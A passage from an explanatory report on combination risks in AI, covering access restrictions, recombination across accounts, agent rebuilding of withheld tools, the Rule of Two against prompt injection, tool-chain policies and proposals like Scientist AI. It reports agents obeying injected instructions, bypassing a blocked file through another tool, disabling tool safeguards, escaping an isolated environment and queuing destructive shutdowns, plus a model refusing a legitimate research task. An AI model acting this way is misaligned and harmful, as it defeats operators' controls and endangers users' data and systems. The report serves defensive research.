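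The measured losses were much smaller than that worst case. The model answered 92 questions in neighbouring subjects correctly under a biology restriction alone and under a chemistry restriction alone, and it got three of them wrong when both were applied together. The combination also made its predictions of ordinary text 18% worse on a standard measure, although the researchers had allowed at most 10% when they selected each profile. A developer who approved each restriction separately could unintentionally give its most restricted users a noticeably worse model.

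These restrictions can only hold against users who send requests to the model and cannot alter its weights, because retraining removes them. The results are averages over a set of questions, so a determined user might still find prompts that recover a suppressed ability. Larger models may also behave differently.

### Recombination

AI systems that are safe separately can be misused together, as can separate accounts, or an AI model and a specialised scientific tool. Each operator sees only part of the work, and that part may be harmless.

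In the earlier example, the five-flag rule catches the attacker 97% of the time when all 200 requests come from one account. If the same requests are spread evenly over five accounts that the developer cannot connect, the chance that any of them reaches five flags is only 22%. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the developer can no longer add up the flags from all the requests. Spreading the requests over several companies would have the same effect, unless the companies shared what they saw.

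AI agents add another version of the problem because much of their work happens outside the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that evaluators don't see when they test either one alone. An agent can help a user choose the right tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results, so the user needs less expertise. It can also combine several tools in one long project, which mainly helps people who are already experts.

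Monitors built for chatbots will miss much of this. The brief points out that signs of misuse may be spread across the tools an agent uses, the code it runs and the data it reads, with no single exchange that looks suspicious. It recommends separate monitoring for such work, with extra authorisation and human review for the riskier kinds. Safeguards inside each biological tool are unlikely to be enough, since experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. But developers can monitor only their own agents, not every tool, laboratory and rival model, and the Frontier Model Forum concludes that no company can manage these risks alone.

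Operators at a later stage of the workflow can sometimes see what the AI developer cannot. A DNA synthesis company can screen an order for dangerous sequences without knowing which models the customer consulted or how many accounts they used, because the customer has to bring the separate pieces together to place the order. The operator of an automated laboratory is in a similar position if it reviews the whole experiment.

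### Substitution and the rebuilding of withheld tools

An access rule also does little if people can get the same ability elsewhere. Developers who limit access to a biological AI tool have traditionally been able to rely on such tools being hard to build. Dozens of researchers worked on OpenFold, an open reconstruction of the protein-prediction system AlphaFold2. Coding agents may be making this kind of work easier.

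The UK AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested this in *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, October 2026). They asked four AI agents to recreate selected functions of three biological or chemical design tools. One tool was closed, meaning its developer had published a paper about it but not its code or weights. The other two were open, so the researchers could compare the agents' versions with the originals.

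Each agent worked for 12 hours with one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers supplied training data and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. Each agent had three attempts under each condition, for 72 attempts in all. The researchers scored each new tool on one main performance measure, as a percentage of the original tool's score.

For the closed tool, all four agents averaged between 99% and 102% of the original's score. For the simpler of the two open tools, the agents' averages ranged from 76.7% to 109.5% when they had the full paper. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. One seemed to match it but had returned structures scientists already knew instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. The average attempt cost about $13 to $31, depending on the tool.

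Publishing less about a tool made little difference. For the simpler open tool, the agents averaged 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. For the closed tool, having the paper gave them no advantage, perhaps because nearly every attempt already scored close to the maximum.

These scores exaggerate how completely the agents rebuilt the tools. They cover one measure of one function, and an agent can work towards that measure and neglect everything else. The score for the closed tool measured whether the proposed molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful or harmful. The agents may also have remembered some of the published work from their training. An automated check found clear or suggestive signs of this in 24 of the 72 attempts, most of them involving the simpler open tool. Three tools are also too few to support a general rule about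 which ones agents can rebuild.

The test shows that keeping code private is no longer a dependable way to control access. It also gives a small example of how users can substitute one model for another. The researchers wanted to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Its refusal did not protect the tools, because four other agents accepted the task, two of them with openly available weights.

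Rebuilding a tool requires a description of it, programming skill, computing power and training data. The first three were easy to obtain in this test, but the researchers gave the agents the data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest that controlling data deserves more attention. If the data is scarce and its holders can protect it, even an agent that is excellent at programming cannot rebuild the tool. If the data is already public, restricting the finished tool may gain the developer only a little time.

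### Privacy and fairness

To detect a pattern that takes months to appear, a developer has to keep a record of what each user asked. If it only checks requests individually, it can discard each one afterwards. The records include scientists' unpublished ideas, companies' trade secrets, and many people's private matters. They can leak, and the developer or a government could later use them for something other than preventing attacks.

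Detecting recombination reduces privacy even further. To notice that five accounts belong to one project, a developer has to link them, and the most reliable way is to verify who owns each one. Companies would have to share information about their users to notice that a project is divided among them. Giving the gate more information about the whole workflow reduces privacy for all users, almost none of whom are doing anything wrong.

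*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes three tiers of access, with regulators rather than developers setting the boundaries. People could use less capable systems, meant for learning, without giving their names. Systems for research and development would require registration, and sometimes identity checks and monitoring. Only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems, and their activity would be fully logged.

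This would protect students and casual users, but the rules depend on the system rather than its use. A person outside a vetted organisation could not use a frontier model even to edit a letter. A combination gate could give that person access and require identification only when their requests came near a dangerous step. Toh and Jain's approach is easier to enforce because the operator doesn't have to interpret anyone's work. It also places a system in the highest tier indicated by any single feature, such as capability or autonomy, so it does not separately account for moderate features that are dangerous only in combination.

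Fairness is a problem wherever trust depends on belonging to an institution. A university or a drug company can easily show that it is legitimate and has good information security. An independent researcher, a new company or a laboratory in a poor country may do equally valuable work but find this much harder to show. They are also less likely to know someone at the AI company who can correct a mistake.

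A user's affiliation can also count against them. In September 2026 The National (2026) reported that Anthropic was banning a cluster of accounts over biological research that it considered suspicious. Anthropic said that one reason was the institution associated with a research grant, but it did not name the institution or explain the concern. Context like this can be good evidence, since the same experiment may be routine in one place and alarming in another. Withholding the details may also avoid warning other attackers. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had specific information about the institution or was relying on a broader judgement that would also exclude innocent scientists there.

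A developer can limit the damage from such errors by offering a flagged user human review and an appeal before closing the account, at least when the danger is not immediate. It can also reserve identity checks and long-term records for work near the critical steps, so that most users remain anonymous. But the early parts of a harmful project often look harmless, so by the time someone reaches a critical step, the developer may have no records connecting it to their earlier work.

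## Limiting the permissions an AI agent holds together

The operator grants an AI agent's permissions, so they are easier to know than the capabilities a human user already has, which a developer has to guess. Today's most explicit limits on combining capabilities therefore apply to agents, although engineers wrote them to prevent data theft rather than catastrophes.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

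In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI model will read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives all its input as one stream of text and can't reliably distinguish the attacker's instructions from its user's, so it may follow the attacker's.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three permissions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attack needs all three, because the attacker reaches the agent through untrusted content, and the agent must then be able to read the private data and send it out.

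Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, turned this idea into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state includes actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule covers more than theft. A session lasts as long as the agent keeps the same context window, the text that the model can take into account. If a task requires all three properties and the agent can't start a new session partway through, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

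Meta took the name from a rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. *The Rule Of 2*, in *Chromium Docs*, allows a piece of code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison (2025) dates the rule to 2019. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake in handling a malicious image can corrupt the computer's memory and let an attacker take over the program. If that program has high privilege, it can reach everything the user can.

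Chromium's developers can comply with the rule by using a safer language, running the code in a sandbox (a process with few privileges) or proving that the input comes from a trusted source. The security team generally refuses new code that combines all three properties, although some older code still does. The people who enforce the rule acknowledge that it stops developers from shipping some features, because starting a separate process can take too many computing resources. Browser users rarely care which language the programmers chose, but agent users usually want all three of Meta's properties and will notice losing any of them.

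### Three ways to restrict an email assistant

Meta's main example is an assistant that summarises new email, searches the inbox and sends replies. An attacker could send it a message with instructions to collect private emails and forward them. Suppose the assistant works for a photographer who gets enquiries from strangers and keeps clients' contracts in the same inbox.

To drop property A, the photographer could let the assistant read only emails from trusted senders. It could then search old contracts and answer regular clients unsupervised, but it could not read enquiries from new clients. A trusted client might also forward a stranger's message with instructions hidden in it, and the assistant would then read them.

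To drop B, the photographer would have to keep the assistant away from the existing inbox and every other sensitive system. The assistant could answer general enquiries from a separate address using a public price list, but it could not check a booking or recall what a client had asked for. B is the hardest property to remove from an email assistant. In *Agents Rule of Two*, the security researcher mbgsec asks how anyone would separate untrusted emails from private ones. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classes an assistant's contacts and drafts as trusted and incoming emails as untrusted. But an incoming email can also be confidential, so a single tool for reading email may give the assistant both A and B.

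To drop C, the photographer could let the assistant read everything but either restrict its emails to trusted recipients or check each draft before it goes out. The assistant would no longer answer strangers overnight, and it would need approval to delete anything. This is probably the smallest loss of the three. A list of trusted recipients limits who can receive stolen data, though an injected instruction might still cause the assistant to send one client's contract to another client.

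### Fixed rules and filters

Developers can also leave the agent's permissions unchanged and use a filter to detect malicious instructions or actions. If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Willison, in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, calls 99% a failing grade in application security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. He was responding to an article in The Economist that recommended following the example of Victorian engineers, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. Overbuilding protects against random flaws, but attackers deliberately target weak points.

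Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports that 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. For most of the defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

If an agent has no channel to the outside, attempts to steal data through it fail no matter how often they are repeated. OpenAI applies this principle in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the setting disables certain tools and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Injected text can still distort an answer. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page acknowledges that the setting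 disables or limits some useful features, and the company does not think most users need it.

A fixed rule can still have gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that data might still escape through connected apps or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes several products in which data could escape through a permitted destination. In one case, Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, but removed one permitted category after a researcher showed that it could leak personal details. Engineers can look for such gaps by examining the rule, whereas a filter's mistakes are harder to find in advance. Closing a gap in the rule also stops every attack that depended on it.

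Filters have improved since the test of the 12 defences. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with a classifier that checks their actions. An outside company tried 72 scenarios ten times each. Even if the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would be consistent with the result. The attacks were also tuned to an earlier Claude model, not the ones tested, and fixed attacks had made the 12 published defences look strong too. Willison therefore wanted more independent confirmation before accepting that Anthropic had solved the problem.

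### Policies over chains of tools

Developers need software to enforce such rules, because a coding agent may have dozens of tools and use them in any order. Checking each tool separately is not enough, because a file reader and a web client may each be acceptable, but an agent with both can publish an internal document. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities appeared only when the agent used several tools.

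Schneider and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built software that calculates one policy for a whole chain of tools. Each tool comes with a description of how sensitive its data is, whether it can send data outside the organisation and where on the network it may run. There are four levels of sensitivity: public, internal, confidential and restricted. Before a session starts, the software combines the descriptions by taking the strictest value of each. For sensitivity, this is

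C = max(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

where C₁ to Cₙ are the levels of the *n* tools. If C is confidential or higher and any tool can send data outside, the software refuses the whole set. Adding another tool can make the combined policy stricter but never looser.

The software has to check the whole set because checking pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one tool may run in network zones 1 and 2, another in 2 and 3, and a third in 1 and 3. Every pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

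The software also tracks what the agent actually reads during the session. In one demonstration, an agent reads public documents and then looks up confidential salary data. When it later tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. An agent that has read only public documents can post its summary.

This is stricter in one respect than Meta's rule, which allows an agent with private data and an outside channel to work unsupervised if all its inputs are trustworthy. Schneider and colleagues assume that the agent's choice of tools is never predictable, so they keep sensitive data away from outside channels whatever the agent has read.

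They tested the first stage on 32 tools governed by 16 policies and counted how many combinations of policies the software refused. The software's strict mode requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set. The looser mode drops that requirement but still keeps all non-public data away from tools that can send it outside.

| Combinations of policies | Refused in strict mode | Refused in looser mode |
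|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 sets of three | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These figures don't measure the rate of attacks prevented, and they would change with a different set of tools. In strict mode, the clearance requirement accounted for 91 of the 95 refused pairs, but the looser mode also refused 47 of those 91. All 51 pairs refused in the looser mode included a policy that allows data to go outside. In both modes, the policy for sending email was incompatible with every other policy, so the photographer's assistant could not have looked up a document and sent an email in the same session.

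A refusal may prevent a leak or just obstruct useful work, and the software cannot distinguish the two cases. Schneider and colleagues would rather the software refuse too often than too rarely, because users can report an unnecessary refusal and get the policy corrected, but nobody can undo a leak. That argument is weaker if users can turn the protection off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, started in a mode that skips permission checks.

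### Withholding tools until the task needs them

An agent can obey the Rule of Two and still have many tools it doesn't need. The older principle of least privilege addresses this problem by saying that a component should have only the authority its current task requires. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

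Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, describe software that applies least privilege at every step. The software knows what each tool requires, what it produces and how risky it is. It looks for a sequence of tools that leads from the current situation to the user's goal with the lowest score, where

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, which determines how strongly the software avoids risk. At λ = 2, one high-risk step counts as much as nine low-risk ones.

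The agent sees only the tools it needs next, and it sees a risky tool only after a trusted source has authorised its use. While the agent is summarising an email, it does not see the tool for sending one. If the user asks for a reply, the sending tool appears once the agent has a confirmed recipient.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote 80 tasks in which a risky tool looked useful before the agent had authorisation to use it, and added them to 102 ordinary tasks. They then injected instructions into the material the agent read during the 80 risky tasks. A simulated agent obeyed these instructions whenever it could see the necessary tool. The attacks always succeeded when the agent could see all 100 tools. They succeeded 25% of the time when it saw only the tools it needed next, and never when risky tools also required authorisation. With seven real models, the attacks succeeded at the same 25% and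 0% rates under these two restrictions, and all seven models completed the tasks that required an authorised risky action.

The attack success rate of zero is almost guaranteed by design, because a model cannot call a tool that the software withholds. The 25% rate reflects the choice of tasks, since 20 of the 80 contained a risky shortcut. The method's failures are more informative. When the researchers let injected text forge an authorisation, the attack success rate returned to 25%. When they set λ too low, at 0.5, the agent failed half of the tasks that required an authorised action. The method also can't stop an attacker from misusing a tool after it has been authorised, for instance by changing the content of an email. Iyer and Suresh Babu have not yet tested it on tasks that other people wrote.

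### Pairs that are still dangerous

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected that its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may cause damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter, such as those inside a sandbox. Meta nevertheless changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule more consistent, but it requires the operator to recognise every sensitive system.

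B and C can be dangerous together without any attacker. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not sufficiently protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, spam or less serious results of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer.

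### Work that requires all three properties

Many useful agents need all three properties, and Meta concedes that some of the uses people most want will not fit the rule well. One example is an agent meant to work in the background without waiting for approval.

A developer can sometimes narrow a property instead of removing it. Meta's hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, but it opens only addresses from trusted sources and asks before it books anything. An agent's permissions can also change partway through a task. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose its connection to the outside before it opens internal systems. Hostile text from the web may still be in its context window, but it can no longer make the agent send data out.

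Another solution is to divide the work between models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a design, originally Willison's, in which one model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted content directly. A second model reads the content but has no tools and can only return values. A system called CaMeL extends this design by tracking where each piece of data came from. According to *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of agents under prompt injection, with provable security, while an undefended agent solved 84%. *Trident* (2026) divides the work further, using separate models for the plan, the data and the security policy. The model that reads untrusted data must answer in a predefined format, and ordinary software checks every model's output.

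CaMeL loses only seven percentage points on this test by dividing the work, much less than an email assistant would lose without access to the inbox. But dividing the work can't remove every influence of untrusted content. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) points out that such content can mislead an agent's judgement even if it contains no commands. If a user asks an agent to choose the best of several offers, the agent may choose a dishonest one even though it followed only the user's instructions.

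### Information that passes between sessions and agents

Two agents can break the rule together while each appears to obey it. Suppose one agent browses the web and saves notes in a shared folder. A second agent has access to private data and can communicate externally, and its operator believes it reads only trusted files. If the second agent reads the notes, an attacker's text can reach it, and it then has all three properties. The operator should have counted the notes as untrusted input, but nothing in the folder shows where they came from.

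The same thing can happen with one agent over several sessions if it keeps notes for itself. mbgsec asks whether writing such notes counts as changing state under Meta's Rule of Two, and argues that the question will become crucial as more agents keep lasting memories. Users can also assemble the dangerous combination themselves, which is the agent equivalent of recombination across user accounts. Willison warns that when people connect tools from different suppliers, the suppliers can no longer protect them. *Guardrails Between Agents* notes that the Rule of Two applies its limit within each agent's own session, under that agent's owner.

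The best remedy is to keep the labels attached to the data when it moves. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* proposes marking sensitive data when an agent reads it and blocking its transfer to unauthorised destinations, including other users' sessions. Schneider and colleagues' software can start a session at the sensitivity level of its input instead of at the public level. But a label protects data only while every system that handles the data preserves the label, and separate companies would have to agree on what the labels mean.

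### When approval becomes routine

Under Meta's rule, human approval is the main safeguard for an agent with all three properties. Meta warns that a user may confirm an action without looking at it, and Anthropic's figures suggest that this happens often. Claude Code users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. Partway through a session, 1,053 paid testers received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

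The testers knew they were in a study and their own projects were not at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a safeguard that misses six out of seven dangerous commands cannot justify giving an agent all three properties.

One response is to ask people to make fewer, more meaningful decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may have rejected plans more for quality than for safety, but the higher rate suggests that they read plans more carefully.

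Another response is to let software do the checking. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Combining it with the testers' decisions would have raised that only to 89.6%, because people caught six commands that the classifier missed. Anthropic made the classifier the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. Willison agreed that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Meta is also researching automated oversight. However, if a classifier replaces the person, an agent with all three properties again depends on a filter that usually works but can fail.

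### From data theft to catastrophic harm

The Rule of Two works well against data theft because engineers know which permissions the theft requires and can remove any one of them. It assumes an honest user and an attacker who sends hostile text from outside. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon gives the agent its instructions directly and may not need any private data. An agent could follow the rule and still help that person, and Meta lists helping attackers among the threats the rule does not cover.

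An operator could apply the same method to a different combination. For example, an automated laboratory could forbid any agent from both designing a biological experiment and starting it without review. The software would only check which tools the agent had, so it would not have to work out the agent's intentions. Schneider and colleagues propose using their system against severe risks, either in every session or only after a model crosses a capability threshold. But they tested rules about data sensitivity, and someone would have to identify the dangerous combinations in biology before writing rules about them. A user could also get around such a rule by taking a design from one company's agent to another company's laboratory.

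Permission rules carry over better when the danger comes from the agent itself, because the software blocks a forbidden chain whether an attacker suggested it or the agent chose it. This works only if the agent cannot get around the software, which is not guaranteed, as the OpenAI models that escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 show. Willison describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent was following injected instructions. When one tool blocked its access to a protected file, the agent decided to read the file with another. An operator therefore has to enforce each limit across every tool the agent can reach, including general-purpose tools that can do the work of many others.

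## Keeping autonomy, generality and high intelligence apart

Some researchers would rather not build agents that could get around their permission rules. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks the gravest risks come from AI systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes letting developers build systems that are strong in one or two of these properties and holding back those strong in all three.

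### Aguirre's definitions and rules

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. It has strong generality if it works across a wide range of tasks, including some it was never trained for, and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is a general model.

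A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is intelligent but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre considered GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to be general but not strongly intelligent or autonomous.

This is a combination gate on three properties, although the rules get stricter as a system gains each one.

| Type of system | Before training | Before deployment |
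|---|---|---|
| Strong in none | No requirements | No requirements |
| Strong in one | No requirements | Depends on risk and use; may include a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as an off switch that nobody can remove |
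| Above either computing cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A developer could therefore build a system with all three properties if it could guarantee that the risk was low enough. Aguirre doubts that anyone can yet give that guarantee for the most capable systems.

Because regulation takes years, Aguirre would begin with legal liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it caused, even without being at fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer would face only ordinary liability if it showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive. A passive system can do very little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification.

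As a backstop, Aguirre suggested capping computation at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for running it. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, which could include security features that require regular permission from a remote overseer. Under the proposal, the United States would first ask companies to pause larger training runs, then introduce licensing, and later negotiate an international agency like the one for nuclear energy.

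The caps would become less effective as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general models, a system that needed 10²⁷ operations in 2025 would need about 10²⁵ in 2030. The agency would have to keep lowering the caps, which would affect more and more ordinary computing.

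The gate is also poorly suited to preventing misuse, because a human user can supply the autonomy. A passive model with expert knowledge of many fields has only two of the three properties, but it could still advise someone trying to make a weapon. Aguirre recognises this problem and suggests that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive.

### Scientist AI

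Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, leads a project to make an AI system as intelligent as possible without giving it goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes three pillars of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. Affordances are the ways an agent can act on the world. A completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

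Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they associate with loss of control, so removing any one would prevent most of those dangers. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, has no goals and very limited affordances. They restrict both because agency is a matter of degree and one restriction might be incomplete. In terms of Aguirre's scheme, Scientist AI could have strong generality and intelligence but would lack autonomy.

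The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. If two theories explain the data equally well and only one predicts that an action will be harmful, the estimate reflects both. The system keeps no memory between questions, which makes pursuing a plan over time harder.

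Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from an ordinary language model, which may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text it learns to predict. Scientist AI would treat a sentence as evidence that a particular person wrote it, and separately estimate whether the sentence was true. If it read a story about a machine resisting shutdown, it would try to explain the story rather than imitate it.

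Scientists could use such a system to compare theories and choose informative experiments. It could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. Scientist AI would predict the likely consequences, and separate controls would help decide whether the agent could install it.

### From proposal to working system

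The main advance since 2025 has been theoretical. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, analyse the part of Scientist AI that makes predictions. They require that its training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. Under certain assumptions, they prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here a predictor is dangerous if it would still pose too high a risk of a specified harm after a safety check on its outputs. The researchers group possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is an upper limit on the factor by which training could multiply that share.

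Suppose R is one in a billion. The probability is then at most one in a million if C is 1,000, but could be as high as 10% if C is 100 million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors for causing harm. These reasons are plausible, but the proof doesn't give a measured value for either number.

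The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents that someone builds around the predictor. The researchers specify what converting text into evidence must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it. LawZero, Bengio's research organisation in Montreal, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero wants to build a guardrail that companies can attach to the models they already have, a more modest immediate goal than completely replacing those models.

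### The Singapore Consensus

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities uses Aguirre's diagram of the three properties and sets out a line of research on limiting each one. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies, government institutes and universities.

Researchers would limit autonomy by improving the sandboxes that confine agents, and generality by using unlearning to suppress abilities in high-risk subjects. They would limit intelligence by matching a model's ability to the difficulty and danger of the task. Many people ask AI systems only for facts, summaries or ideas, which a less capable model can often provide.

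The contributors conclude that developers have many techniques to choose from, but these are "not always reliable or competitive in practical applications". Even the best unlearning methods meant to resist tampering withstand only several hundred steps of retraining, and they also prevent some beneficial uses. Unlearning is also a weak way to limit generality in Aguirre's sense, since a model that has lost its knowledge of virology can still do thousands of other things.

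The Consensus also includes research on using non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI to supervise agents. It covers technical research rather than policy, so support for this work does not imply support for Aguirre's licensing rules or computing caps.

### Turning a passive model into an agent

Fairly simple software can turn a model that only answers questions into part of an agent. The software asks the model what someone should do next to achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again. The model's weights don't change, but the combined system now has a goal, a memory and the means to act.

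Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. They propose that a second copy of the system assess each question and answer and block any that pose too great a risk. They also say that technical measures aren't enough without laws and international agreements. In their 2026 work, any agency the system needs comes from separate code that people can inspect, and the predictor checks proposed actions.

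This is a good answer if a responsible operator runs the whole system, because reading the code that sets the goal is easier than finding a hidden goal in a model's weights. But like any safeguard outside the weights, it offers little protection against someone who has a copy of the predictor.

Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes models that someone could easily turn into agents, which may leave very few systems that are general and highly intelligent but don't count as autonomous. Aguirre concedes that such systems may be hard to build. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or to avoid questions that ask what to do. Either restriction would make a model less useful. For example, a model with the second restriction would avoid a doctor's question about how to treat a patient.

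### Commercial demand for all three

Companies want AI systems that can do a whole job, which often requires all three properties. A developer that alone avoided combining them could lose customers to one that didn't. Aguirre thinks developers are trying to capture a large share of the world's $100 trillion annual economic output by automating human work. Governments also fear that a rival will gain a military advantage.

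Aguirre's liability rules are meant to change this calculation by making developers pay for the harm their systems cause. He also argues that much of the benefit would remain, because people could use powerful specialised tools and general assistants under human control. AlphaFold, a specialised tool, achieved its results with about 1/100,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. Aguirre admits that some medical advances would take longer and calls this "a real cost".

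Some customers may want restrictions. The Singapore Consensus identifies concerns about reliability and security as a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents, so customers might pay for a dependable guardrail. But an autonomous agent with a guardrail can still combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. LawZero's immediate goal therefore fits the market better than Aguirre's proposal, because it makes the combination safer without preventing it.

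### Properties that grow together

Autonomy, generality and intelligence may also be difficult to improve separately, because, according to Aguirre, pushing hard on any one of them tends to increase the other two. For instance, a model that gets better at solving long problems is likely to get better at planning its own actions.

Bengio's group responds by changing how the model learns. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes unintended goals partly to training models to please their users, which teaches them to choose answers based on their effects. Scientist AI would not receive that training. Bengio and colleagues add that it would assign higher probability to simpler explanations, which would put a theory with a hidden agenda at a disadvantage. If the agenda took ten extra bits to describe, the theory would start out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without it.

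The predictions themselves could still affect events. An election forecast could change how people vote, and several different forecasts might each come true if published. A system that could choose among them would have some power over the result. Bengio and colleagues would ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, or have openly specified rules choose among the forecasts.

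These replies explain how a very capable predictor could lack goals, but only experiments can show whether developers can train one that competes with ordinary models. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than leading AI models.

### The agents of late 2026

In 2025, Aguirre described most AI systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something", according to the podcast network TWiT. By late 2026, though, general-purpose agents were writing software, doing research and using other programs for long periods with little supervision. The strongest of them plausibly meet all three of Aguirre's definitions.

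That does not make them full artificial general intelligence (AGI), which by Aguirre's definition requires performing nearly all human intellectual tasks at or above the level of top experts. His threshold for strong intelligence is lower, so governments applying his rules would have to license many of the leading agents already in use, as well as hold back future ones. Aguirre warned that withdrawing a deployed system is exceedingly difficult.

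Organisations can still keep autonomy, generality and high intelligence apart in a particular deployment. A hospital could use a narrow model to read scans, and a company could require a general agent to get approval before acting. But these limits apply only to deployments where organisations adopt them. The Singapore Consensus estimates that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, so others can soon build agents of similar ability without the same limits.

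A guardrail based on Scientist AI would not require anyone to withdraw these agents. But Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, so LawZero would have to build one that matches agents companies already sell and keep improving.

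## Arguing that a model lacks a necessary ability

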